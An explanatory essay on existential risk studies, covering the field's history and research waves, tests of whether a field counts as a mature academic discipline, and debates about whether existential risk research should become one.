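# Existential Risk Research as an Academic Discipline and the Evidence of Its Influence on Policy

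## What existential risk studies is and where it came from

Existential risk studies is the field of research on events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence beyond human control. Researchers also study lesser worldwide disasters, from which humanity might recover, and look for ways to make both kinds less likely. The field is young and small. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the Scopus database of academic publications and found 455 documents up to 2024 for the term "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", though such a search misses the reports and forum posts in which much of the work appears. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether it has become a mature academic discipline, whether it has changed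 what governments do, and whether it has made catastrophe any less likely.

### Two kinds of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this category by sorting dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a danger threatens one person, a locality or the whole world. Intensity is whether the harm is endurable, meaning people can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning it kills them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss and a genocide is a local, terminal one, while existential risks are global and terminal.

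Bostrom's main example from the twentieth century is all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential disaster in his view, because humanity's long-run potential would survive it. A permanent collapse of civilisation would be one even if some people lived on, because that potential would be lost.

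Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

Existential risks are the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the wider term loosely for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region escapes it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not. They deliberately left the threshold between those two points vague, and later authors often set it much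 higher, at the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

Bostrom and Cirkovic argued for studying dangers such as volcanoes, tyrannies and pandemics together, partly because different disasters can cause harm in similar ways. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw huge amounts of soot and fine particles into the atmosphere, with large effects on climate. Many disasters also do much of their damage afterwards, through the breakdown of social order. Bostrom and Cirkovic also argued that studying the dangers together helps set priorities, because someone who looks at one danger at a time cannot rank it against the others and may miss that a precaution against it makes another danger worse. These are reasons to compare the risks, but it is less obvious that they justify a separate discipline.

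### From the atomic scientists to the research centres

Writers imagined the end of humanity long before scientists studied it. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that empties the world, in 1826. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) points out that naturalists had largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons. Even then, until the second half of the twentieth century, the only plausible cause of human extinction that scientists agreed on was the eventual heat death of the universe.

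In 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* out of worry about what the weapon they had built might lead to. In 1947 the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The editors first set the clock at seven minutes to midnight. They moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the first thermonuclear tests, and to seventeen in 1991. In a 1955 manifesto, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on disarmament.

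In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*. The report used computer models of population, consumption and pollution to warn that growth would hit its limits within a century. In the early 1980s atmospheric scientists described "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, causing crops to fail worldwide. They drew partly on a new hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs by blocking sunlight.

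Most of these people campaigned about a particular danger, often one that their own science had created or uncovered. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because he treated all such dangers together and judged them by the harm they would do to humanity's future. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute followed in 2014.

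Sources disagree on when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was founded. Sundaram and Mani, who both work there, give 2011, while Beard and Torres give 2012. The earlier date refers to a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), published by the centre, counts its ten years from that conversation. Price and Tallinn then teamed up with the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had estimated in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* that civilisation had about an even chance of surviving the next hundred years.

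When the University of Cambridge announced the project in November 2012, it still described the three as proposing a centre. The acting manager wrote in 2013, in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, that they had founded it "last year", before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn's seed money and staff time from the Oxford institute supported it during that stage, and the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. So 2012 is a better founding date than 2011, when the idea arose, or 2015, when the centre first had a standing research staff.

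### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres sort the research since 2002 into three waves, each with its own definitions, values, classifications and methods. They call the waves paradigms but add that they overlap, that none has replaced another, and that scholars have moved between them without feeling that they had greatly changed their minds. Both place themselves in the newest wave, which may bias their criticism of the older two.

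**The transhumanist wave.** Total utilitarianism and transhumanism shaped the earliest work. Total utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it increases the total wellbeing in the universe, so adding happy people counts as a gain. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Anyone who accepts both views will see extinction as an almost unimaginable loss, because it would prevent the existence of both future people and the enhanced "posthumans" who might have spread across the galaxy.

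The usual method was to name a cause, trace the events leading from trigger to catastrophe, and look for a point at which to interrupt them. This could be quite informal. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable in his judgment. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and nuclear war second. Third is the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down, ahead of a genetically engineered pathogen. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion rather than a finding.

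Early researchers also drew conclusions from humanity's place in time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length in 1996. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and compare the hypothesis that 200 billion people will ever live with the hypothesis that 100 trillion will. If I am a random draw from everyone who ever lives, my chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is 200 billion and one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Learning that I am among the first 100 billion therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller total by 500, which makes an earlier end more likely. Beard and Torres report that researchers in the field widely accepted such arguments, while people outside it were generally sceptical.

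**The effective altruist wave.** Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It grew after 2009 around groups such as Giving What We Can, which the philosopher Toby Ord co-founded to encourage large donations to highly effective charities. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and they first prioritised global poverty. Some then reasoned that if everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and most of the people who will ever live are still to come, future people should come first. This reasoning is the core of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism, but longtermism requires neither utilitarianism nor transhumanism.

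The argument's force comes from expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasts another ten million years. If that figure is right and each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives.

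The calculation requires a probability of extinction, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate one. Researchers in this wave took the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can assign on limited evidence and revise as more comes in. They surveyed experts, built simple mathematical models and sometimes published their own best guesses. When they ranked causes, many chose to focus on the control of advanced AI and on extreme biological risks, where they thought extra effort would achieve the most. The movement also brought the field money and recruits. Beard and Torres write that it helped to found several centres, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and that longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field by 2020, perhaps a majority.

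In the later systems wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have focused less on the single trigger of a catastrophe and more on why a society would fail to withstand it. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars at the University of Copenhagen, distinguish between hazard, vulnerability and exposure. In a super-eruption, the eruption is the hazard, dependence on harvests that can fail everywhere at once is a vulnerability, and the worldwide loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects the two. On this view, a fairly modest shock could bring down a fragile civilisation.

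In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER similarly broke a global catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure by people or institutions to stop it. Sundaram and Mani list the common methods as horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new threats), structured questioning of experts, scenario exercises and assessments of whole systems. The group doesn't share a single ethical theory. Some members care mainly about the harm a catastrophe would do to living people and give little weight to the lost value of a vast future. The Club of Rome's models are an older precedent for the approach.

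Accounts differ on where the first wave ends and the second begins. In the 2020 history, Bayesian reasoning becomes prominent with effective altruism. Beard (2023), in the *Afterword* to the collection *The Era of Global Risk*, lists Bayesian reasoning among the shared assumptions of the first wave, along with utilitarianism and transhumanism. Beard describes the second wave there as a period of rapid growth, with new centres, committed funders, a wider audience and far weaker shared assumptions, but does not mention effective altruism by name. Sundaram and Mani, who say they are following Beard and Torres, put Bostrom's papers in the second wave, although the 2020 history places them at the start of the first.

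The distinction matters because it changes how we understand the field's growth. If the second wave had its own ethics and its own way of handling probability, the field developed around a common core. If it mainly loosened the approach the founders had shared, the field gained people and money while its members came to have less in common. The accounts agree about the newest wave, but it is probably safest to treat the earlier boundary as a convenient way to tell the history.

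### Understanding the risks and reducing them

Throughout this history, the people involved wanted both to study existential risks and to reduce them. CSER's *About us* page lists "Reduce risk" and "Study risks" as separate aims. Tallinn recalled at the centre's anniversary panel that its three founders had wanted three different centres: one with strong links to the British government, one that would give the topic more impact in the world, and one for deep academic research. In its report of the panel, the centre acknowledged a "slight time tradeoff" between writing and teaching on one side and influencing policy on the other.

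Research on nuclear winter shows why scientific accuracy and political influence have to be judged separately. In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues published a model of the climate after a nuclear war in the journal *Science*. Other scientists could test that work by checking its assumptions about smoke and running better models. Sagan had also decided to go public before the paper appeared, with a cover story in the magazine *Parade*, to have more effect on politicians. Judging whether that worked requires evidence about decisions in Washington and Moscow, not about the climate. Beard and Torres cite a report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation, but this leaves open what the two leaders would have done without Sagan's work.

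The same research sometimes serves both aims, adding to knowledge and reducing risk. On Bostrom's account of probability, the physicists who worked out that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere removed an existential risk by calculation alone. Few of the dangers the field studies can be removed this way. A geologist who improves the estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt adds to knowledge, but the danger to the world's food supply does not change until somebody stores food or finds a way to grow it without much sun.

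## How a research field is judged to be a mature discipline

Whether existential risk studies has become a mature discipline depends partly on the definition of a discipline, which scholars who study universities have not agreed on. Some use checklists of intellectual and institutional features. Others count papers, methods and degrees, or map which researchers have written papers together. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same field, so anyone who calls a field mature needs to state the standard they are using.

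### Six characteristics of a discipline

Universities teach many subjects that are not disciplines. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, gives six characteristics that indicate whether a subject is one:

1. It has a particular object of research, such as law or society, though another discipline may study the same object.
2. It has a body of accumulated specialist knowledge about that object, which other disciplines do not generally share.
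3. It has theories and concepts that organise this knowledge.
4. It has its own terminology, suited to the object.
5. It has research methods developed for its own needs.
6. It has institutions, meaning subjects taught at universities, academic departments and professional associations.

Krishnan suggests that institutions may be the most crucial feature of a discipline, because a discipline can only reproduce itself through them. Researchers may share an object of study, a theory and a set of methods, but their work will lapse when they retire if nobody has trained successors. The word "discipline" itself comes from the Latin *disciplina*, which means teaching. According to Krishnan, a new discipline usually begins when an established university creates a professorial chair for it.

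English literature shows that institutions can sustain a subject as a recognised discipline even when it lacks a unifying theory or method and a stable, definable object of research. Krishnan therefore holds that the more of the listed characteristics a field has, the more likely it is to be a recognised discipline. He doesn't weight the characteristics or set a threshold, so two people can apply the list to the same field and disagree.

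Krishnan also notes that fields with "studies" in their names usually emerged after the Second World War and may lack some of the six characteristics, typically theory or methods of their own, which tends to lower their standing. Their members can try to develop what is missing, or they can choose to stay "undisciplined", as scholars in women's studies did in the 1970s. Some people in existential risk studies would also prefer to stay undisciplined.

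In an encyclopedia article on disciplines, Hammarfelt goes further than Krishnan and argues that institutions separate a discipline from a field, a domain or a topic. One definition discussed there, from the sociologist Stephen Turner, defines a discipline by the exchange of graduates between universities. Universities that award degrees in a specialisation employ people who hold such degrees, including graduates of other universities that award them. A small field would find this standard hard to meet. A single centre that trained its own researchers would not meet it, because no other university would grant the degree or hire the graduates.

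The sociologist Jerry Jacobs adds that a large number of colleges and universities must have a department that grants degrees in the subject. By that standard, physics is a discipline, but astronomy may not be. Hammarfelt objects that nobody can say how many departments are enough. Classical languages might also stop being a discipline because universities had closed departments, even if what classicists know had not changed.

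A field's institutions can also hide its intellectual weakness. Hammarfelt cites the historian Kurt Danziger's account of how psychologists took over areas such as personality and motivation, to which they had contributed little. This helped the profession, but psychologists found it much harder to unite the areas intellectually, and the subject became fragmented. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that when a discipline's theory is in crisis, its institutions can keep the discipline going until its members find a new theory. Professorships and departments are therefore good evidence that a field will last, but weaker evidence that its members share a body of knowledge.

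### A four-part test, tried on science communication

Science communication, the study of how scientific knowledge reaches and affects the public, is a useful comparison for existential risk studies because both are young, draw on many disciplines and include practitioners as well as scholars. In *Is science communication its own field?*, Gascoigne, Cheng and colleagues (2010) assessed it against four elements taken from *Academic Disciplines*, an entry in an education encyclopedia: a community of scholars, a history of inquiry, a mode of inquiry that defines how researchers collect data, and a communications network.

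As evidence of community, they cited an international network that had held ten formal conferences since 1989. Recent ones had drawn 500 to 700 people from 50 countries, about half from universities and half from practical jobs such as science writing. The field had several journals of its own, and a US directory listed 51 courses and programmes at 44 universities. For history of inquiry, they cited a steady flow of books, about 115,000 Google results, and the 264 full papers submitted to a 2006 conference in Seoul. For the communications network, they cited the same international network and national associations in countries such as Australia, India and Denmark.

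Gascoigne and colleagues give weaker evidence that science communication has a mode of inquiry. They acknowledge that the field takes its tools and concepts from sociology, psychology, media studies and statistics. They present as its own a focus on how people relate to scientific knowledge, and a debate between two models of communication in which the older "deficit" model had largely given way to one based on dialogue. The encyclopedia entry's definition is stricter, because under it a mode of inquiry must also define how researchers interpret data and what counts as new knowledge. Gascoigne and colleagues quote that longer definition but judge the field by the shorter one.

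The four-part test is also easier to pass than it looks, because one series of conferences can supply evidence for three of the parts. The assessors were hardly neutral, since Gascoigne had been the first elected president of the international network and at least three co-authors sat on its scientific committee. They found that science communication meets all four elements, but they were still "reluctant to press hard" on the claim that it is a discipline, because nobody has laid down clear requirements for one.

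A commentary from the same month, *Science communication, an emerging discipline* (2010), reached a less favourable verdict by looking instead at how clearly the field is defined and how well developed its theories are. It concluded that science communication needed more theory before it could fully emerge as a discipline. The two assessments can both be factually correct, because a field can have busy conferences, journals and degree courses while its members still lack a theory to guide their research.

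### Measuring maturity

Checklists of this kind don't specify how to measure their items. In 2016 a team of researchers tried to fill that gap with a systematic review of how scholars in many areas had judged the maturity of their own fields. They searched three academic platforms and found 123 papers that used at least one criterion of maturity. Only one paper defined "maturity", while the rest either used it without explanation, as if readers knew what it meant, or used it loosely for a desirable state of development.

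The team extracted about 1,200 criteria, measures and types of chart from these papers and grouped them into 24 criteria under nine dimensions. They describe a mature field as one with a well-documented and accessible body of work, a distinct community that accepts it, and clear differences from other fields. Its findings also hold up across methods and settings, researchers elsewhere cite it, and practitioners use it.

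| Dimension | Criteria | Examples of how to measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Number, diversity, collaboration | Rate of new authors; disciplines and countries represented; share of papers with several authors |
| Origins | First papers, foundational theories | Year of the first publication; agreement on which papers came first |
| Publications | Number, outlets, references | Papers per year; share in journals dedicated to the field; average age of references |
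| Research design | Methods, rigour, variables, orientation | Share of papers that use each method, state a research question or test a statistical hypothesis |
| Theory | New theories, use of existing ones | Number of theory-building papers; share of papers that borrow theories from other fields |
| Content | Themes, scope, topics | Papers per theme; consistency of terminology; share of papers that address practitioners' priorities |
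| Impact | Prominence of authors and of publications | Papers per author; citations per year; rank of the journals |
| Diffusion | Adoption in industry, communities of practice, technology | Certificates and training programmes; conference attendance; patents |
| Infrastructure | Academic and research infrastructure | Courses, degrees and graduates; funding obtained |

The team tested the framework on engineering management, using 227 articles by 451 authors from ten years of one journal. Only 83 of the authors had published there more than once, which the team interpreted as a stable core of experts with a regular flow of newcomers. Methods were a weakness, since conceptual frameworks, literature reviews and case studies were much more common than statistical tests of hypotheses. Outside the journal, the team found degree programmes, dedicated journals and professional certificates. They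 judged the field moderately mature overall, though the results varied by criterion.

About 18 per cent of the people writing in a journal named after engineering management gave it as their discipline. The team took this as a sign that the field had become a discipline in its own right, which seems generous given how low that share is for the field's own journal.

The framework's main advantage over a checklist is that two assessors who agree on a measure should get the same number, though they could still disagree about what it means. The team left weights and an overall score to future work and advised users to choose the criteria that suit their field. They warned, for example, that joint authorship is a poor sign of maturity in the humanities, where scholars usually write alone. The papers they reviewed came mostly from business and technology, which may explain why the framework emphasizes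 patents and adoption in industry. Someone assessing existential risk studies would need a substitute for industry, most obviously government.

### The co-authorship test

In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), the physicist Luís Bettencourt and the historian of science David Kaiser use a test that involves much less judgment. They represent a field as a network in which each author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper in the field together. A component is a set of authors who can all reach one another by following links. A young field has many small components, which merge as researchers come to share questions, concepts and methods and find that they can work with people from other groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser propose that a distinct field has formed when one component contains most of the authors.

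Suppose ten authors, A to J, have published five papers. A, B and C wrote one together, D, E and F wrote another, and G and H wrote a third, while I and J each wrote one alone. The largest component has three authors, or 30 per cent of the total. If C then writes a paper with D, F writes one with G, and H writes one with I, the largest component grows to nine authors, everyone except J. A and I have never worked together, but a chain of six links connects them through C, D, F, G and H.

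The average number of co-authors per person has risen only from 1.4 to 2, but the share of authors in the largest component has tripled. If authors had instead written the three new papers within their original groups, the total would also have grown from five papers to eight, but the largest component would still have had three members.

Real fields gain authors as well as links. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that the number of links, L, grows with the number of authors, N, roughly as L = A × N^α, with constants A and α that differ between fields. Each link involves two people, so the average number of co-authors per person is 2L/N, or 2A × N^(α−1). As the field grows, this average stays the same if α equals 1, but if α is above 1, it rises and at some threshold a giant component appears.

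They had first measured this in eight fields, which they defined through keyword and citation searches and asked experts to check. The figures below come from their earlier report, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), except for the last column, which is calculated from the formula.

| Field | Papers | Authors | α | Change in average co-authors when the number of authors doubles |
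|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | about zero |

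The study included cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion near room temperature, as an example of "pathological" science. The field attracted more than 1,600 authors, but they never joined up into a giant component. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of solid experimental or conceptual proof that cold fusion worked, which left the research as a collection of small, separate efforts. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, the published version of the study by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, says that pathological fields seemingly never make the transition, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one such field.

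Until about 1994, quantum computing had no unified conceptual framework, and although the field gained some authors, they did not become more connected on average. That changed once researchers had new algorithms to build on.

Research on H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, is the case most like existential risk studies. Much of it responded to human deaths and the fear of a pandemic, and Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that it may not yet have produced concepts or techniques that set it apart from research on other influenza strains. The network of collaboration among its researchers barely became denser as the field grew, so a shared worry can apparently bring many researchers to a topic without giving them much reason to work together.

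In their 2015 paper, Bettencourt and Kaiser dropped cold fusion and added nanotechnology and sustainability science, making nine fields. All nine had gone through the transition, but at very different sizes, such as 18 authors for H5N1 influenza and 6,285 for sustainability science, so no fixed number of researchers makes a field. They also found signs that the nine fields cross the threshold in the same way, much as different liquids boil at different temperatures but obey the same laws near the boiling point. If k is the average number of co-authors and k_c is its value at the threshold, then just above the threshold the share of authors in the giant component grows roughly as the square root of (k/k_c − 1). They call this evidence suggestive because the data for most of the fields were noisy near the threshold.

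A giant component is not enough to show that researchers form a field. Similar transitions occur in the network of all United States patent filers, who do not work in a single field, so the 2008 report treats the transition as probably necessary for a scientific breakthrough but not sufficient. The same report suggests that postdoctoral researchers create many of the links, because they move every few years and write papers with each new group. If so, the test partly measures how academic careers work, and a field with few postdoctoral jobs might look disconnected even if its members agreed with each other.

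The result also depends on where someone draws the field's boundary. The 2008 report counts 25,464 authors on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, while the 2015 paper counts 4,190 up to 2011. For H5N1 influenza, the 2015 paper has the higher count, with 86,885 papers compared with 604 in the 2008 report.

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tried to avoid hand-picked fields by using a computer model to sort 189,000 condensed matter physics preprints into 50 topics, based on the words in their titles and abstracts. The model did not use author information. In 22 topics, the authors went from scattered groups to a loose chain and then to a dense giant component. Another 17 reached only the loose chain, and nine had no giant component (the published counts cover 48 of the 50). Random sets of papers gave quite different results, so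 the pattern reflects something about shared subject matter.

The ten authors illustrate the difference between a loose chain and a dense component. After their joint papers, authors A and I are six links apart. If these two then write a paper together, they are one link apart, and the chain becomes a ring. This makes the component tighter and harder to break. If C and D stopped working together and their link lapsed, the chain would split into groups of three and six, but the ring would keep all nine authors connected.

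The growth of a giant component can depend heavily on how long co-authorship links last. Bettencourt and Kaiser treat two people as permanently linked once they have written a paper together. When Citron and Way let links expire after two or five years, giant components in some topics grew far more slowly or never formed. In the most densely connected topics, such as quantum computing, five-year links made little difference.

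Citron and Way also caution that a field may be well established without a dense component, since some fields have less collaboration between groups. A dense component can also be missing because the database covers the field poorly. Authors who study the mechanical properties of materials formed no giant component in the preprints but did form a dense one in the Web of Science, a larger database that covers experimental work better. Existential risk studies could have the same problem, since much of the work appears in reports and forum posts.

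### Where the tests disagree

English literature counts as a discipline because of its institutions, but its scholars mostly write alone, so a co-authorship map would probably show thousands of unconnected points. By contrast, the 2,292 physicists who wrote about cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space, formed a giant component, but their subject is a topic within theoretical physics, which already has the departments and degrees. Bettencourt and Kaiser's method detects research communities of any size, and only some of those are disciplines in Krishnan's or Turner's sense.

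Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Krishnan's first five characteristics are mostly about shared knowledge, and the sixth is about whether the field can outlive its founders. Three of the four elements that Gascoigne and colleagues used are signs of an active community. Co-authorship is a sign of cooperation, and shared ideas can only be inferred from it. That inference is weak for a field that draws on both philosophy, where people often write alone, and climate science, where they rarely do. Citations, shared terminology and the movement of graduates between universities would help to check it.

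A rising number of papers is not enough to show maturity by any of these standards. More papers may add to the accumulated knowledge on Krishnan's list or to a history of inquiry, but publication quantity is only one of the 24 criteria in the 2016 framework, and extra papers matter in the co-authorship test only if they create new links. Search totals like those Sundaram and Mani found for existential risk are therefore weak evidence of maturity.

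None of the tests measures whether a field benefits anyone outside academia. The 2016 framework comes closest because it includes diffusion, but certificates, patents and adoption by industry show only that people use the research, and even a harmful or useless practice can spread widely. H5N1 research would score poorly on co-authorship even if it had helped health officials contain an outbreak, while research on cosmic strings would pass without having changed anything outside physics.

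## Whether existential risk research should become a discipline at all

People who work on existential risk disagree about whether the subject should become a discipline. Some researchers are trying to build a single science of global risk. Others fear that the habits of established disciplines would make researchers too cautious for a subject they know so little about. Many effective altruists care whether the subject is a discipline only insofar as this helps prevent disasters, and have put much of their effort into specialised fields such as AI safety and biosecurity.

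### Building a science of global risk

One explicit attempt to build the field was a three-year programme at CSER, directed by Martin Rees. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant page, *A Science of Global Risk*, lists an award of $1,606,435 for work from December 2019 to November 2022. The foundation argues that many researchers and officials specialise in one danger, such as climate change or nuclear war, but that these dangers "will not emerge in isolation" and so need to be studied as a class.

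The team planned three connected strands of work: making new tools to forecast global risks and model how the risks affect each other, drafting practical policy proposals with outside collaborators, and gathering a "user community" from universities, industry, government and civil society. CSER lists modelling, logic trees (diagrams that break an event down into possible causes or outcomes), impact assessment and futures studies among the methods.

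The forecasting strand would mostly help with the methods and concepts on Krishnan's list of six characteristics. No strand is meant to establish degrees, departments or professorial chairs, and the "user community" consists of people who manage risks, not students who might one day replace the researchers. The programme tried to create a shared science more than the institutions of a discipline, though Sundaram and Mani have since called for dedicated journals and conferences.

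In June 2022, while the grant was still running, CSER published the abstract of *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which describes the field as being at a crossroads. The questions are, in short:

1. How should researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why put extreme technological risks ahead of other global problems, and what are the possible downsides of the field?
3. What approaches are there to studying and managing these risks?
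4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should its members try to reduce the risks in practice?
6. How diverse is the field, and how would more diversity help it?
7. How should its members reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as the field grows?

The article explores why people might answer these questions differently, but offers no definitive answers. Only the third and fourth questions are mainly about research. It would be odd for an established discipline to leave the first two open, since physicists can do physics without first showing that it deserves priority over other global problems. People in existential risk studies have to ask them because they also see the field as a project for changing the world.

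### Ten researchers imagine the field's future

Existential risk researchers often urge others to think systematically about possible futures, and in spring 2022 SJ Beard of CSER ran an exercise in which ten of them did this for their own field. The participants were mainly early-career researchers visiting Cambridge after an international conference. Beard, Cooke and colleagues believe the exercise was the first of its kind (*Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, 2023).

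They used ParEvo, a web application that the evaluation consultant Rick Davies designed to imitate evolution. *ParEvo* (Davies, Hobson and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously writes a paragraph about what happens next. In the following round, everyone reads all the new paragraphs and continues one of them. A storyline branches if several people continue the same paragraph and ends if nobody does. The aim is to produce a wide range of possible futures, not to predict which will happen.

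Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024) report in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* that participants wrote 77 paragraphs over the exercise's eight rounds, 96 per cent of the number expected. Nine storylines survived and 25 died out. All nine grew from two of the first-round paragraphs, and after the fourth round Beard had worried that only one of these would be left.

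Beard and colleagues group the results under three themes: conflict and rapprochement, agents of change, and the outcomes and impacts of the stories. Participants also sorted the surviving storylines into two piles by the difference they thought most significant. Three people separated futures in which civil society and other outsiders drove change from those in which governments and politicians did. Another common division was between futures in which the field had a global effect and those in which it had a local one. Other participants sorted by whether existential risk researchers were the main actors, or by whether approaches to existential risk were polarised or integrated.

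The ten participants, who study catastrophes, were surprised by some of what they had written together. Three remarked on the dramatic impact of particular individuals, and three on the focus on a small number of research communities. Two were surprised that, in their text, someone used nuclear weapons and little followed. Six were surprised that it included no major catastrophe, a notable omission given their field.

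Davies and colleagues also looked for themes that predicted which storylines would survive. The best predictor was the theme of individual researchers as agents of change, which alone classified 49 of 68 paragraphs correctly. Guessing the more common outcome every time would have got 42 right, and the analysts searched 35 themes, so the pattern may be partly luck. The participants disagreed about which futures were plausible. In three cases, one person's most likely storyline was another's least likely.

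Beard and colleagues concluded that the field's members need ways to resolve conflicts and should plan for how their research might interact with real disasters. They also concluded that members need to think more about what they are trying to achieve and how to tell whether they are making progress. Ten visitors to one centre can't represent the whole field, and the storylines are poor evidence about its future. The conclusion about progress is more telling, because it comes from people with an interest in the field's success.

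Becoming a discipline would meet only part of that need, because researchers could not use shared standards for judging papers to determine whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

### Currie's case for creativity

The philosopher Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* starts from a different worry, that contemporary science is not creative enough to deal with extreme risks from new technology. People who want to build a science of existential risk are often colleagues of those who want to keep it open. Currie, for example, wrote the paper at CSER, with support from the same foundation that paid for *A Science of Global Risk*.

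Currie defines creativity by how people search for solutions. In a cold search, they methodically try the solutions closest to what they already expect to work. In a hot search, they are more willing to jump to distant ones, including some that have failed before. For example, someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next, because they expect a list of odd numbers. Someone searching more widely might consider that the list could also be 1 followed by the odd primes, which would make the next number 11.

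A research community can search widely even if its members are cautious, as long as they start from very different places. It can also fail to benefit from daring members if they lose track of what others have tried. Currie illustrates the effect of communication with a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists choose between two levers on a gambling machine without knowing which pays better. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky early run on the better lever can persuade the whole group to abandon it. If they see fewer of each other's results, some are more likely to keep trying it.

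That model complicates the case for a more unified field, because the co-authorship links that Bettencourt and Kaiser look for might also make a group settle on an answer too early. But real researchers have far more than two options, and co-authoring papers is not the same as seeing each other's results, so the model is more a reason for caution than an estimate of the risk.

Currie next argues that scientific careers reward cold searches. Researchers have to please their peers to get funding and publish papers. Funders usually want explicit goals in advance, which makes open-ended research hard to get funded. Jobs are also scarce. Currie quotes a 2017 editorial in the journal *Nature* reporting that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Even showing interest in a radical idea can damage a scientist's reputation, a danger that Huw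 Price, CSER's co-founder, calls a "reputation trap". Currie presents this as an informal argument with exceptions, and builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's comparison between modern science and science before the mid-nineteenth century.

Caution is often sensible, and Currie does not object to it in general. Existential risks are different because most of the man-made ones have no precedent, so researchers lack past cases from which to build a model. The systems involved are also hard to isolate and have many interacting parts. Currie gives the example of an extreme solar flare that knocks out every satellite. Someone would then have to work out the combined effects on trade, transport, health and politics. Researchers may not even know which dangers to include. When they know so little about where to find good answers, a wide search may be no riskier than a narrow one.

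Currie adds that researchers will get many things wrong in public, especially early on, and that officials might overreact to a false alarm or stop listening after several. This counts somewhat against the rest of Currie's argument, because a more creative field would presumably make more public mistakes. Currie also concedes that the definition of creativity doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, so a field that followed the advice would still need some way to discard bad ideas.

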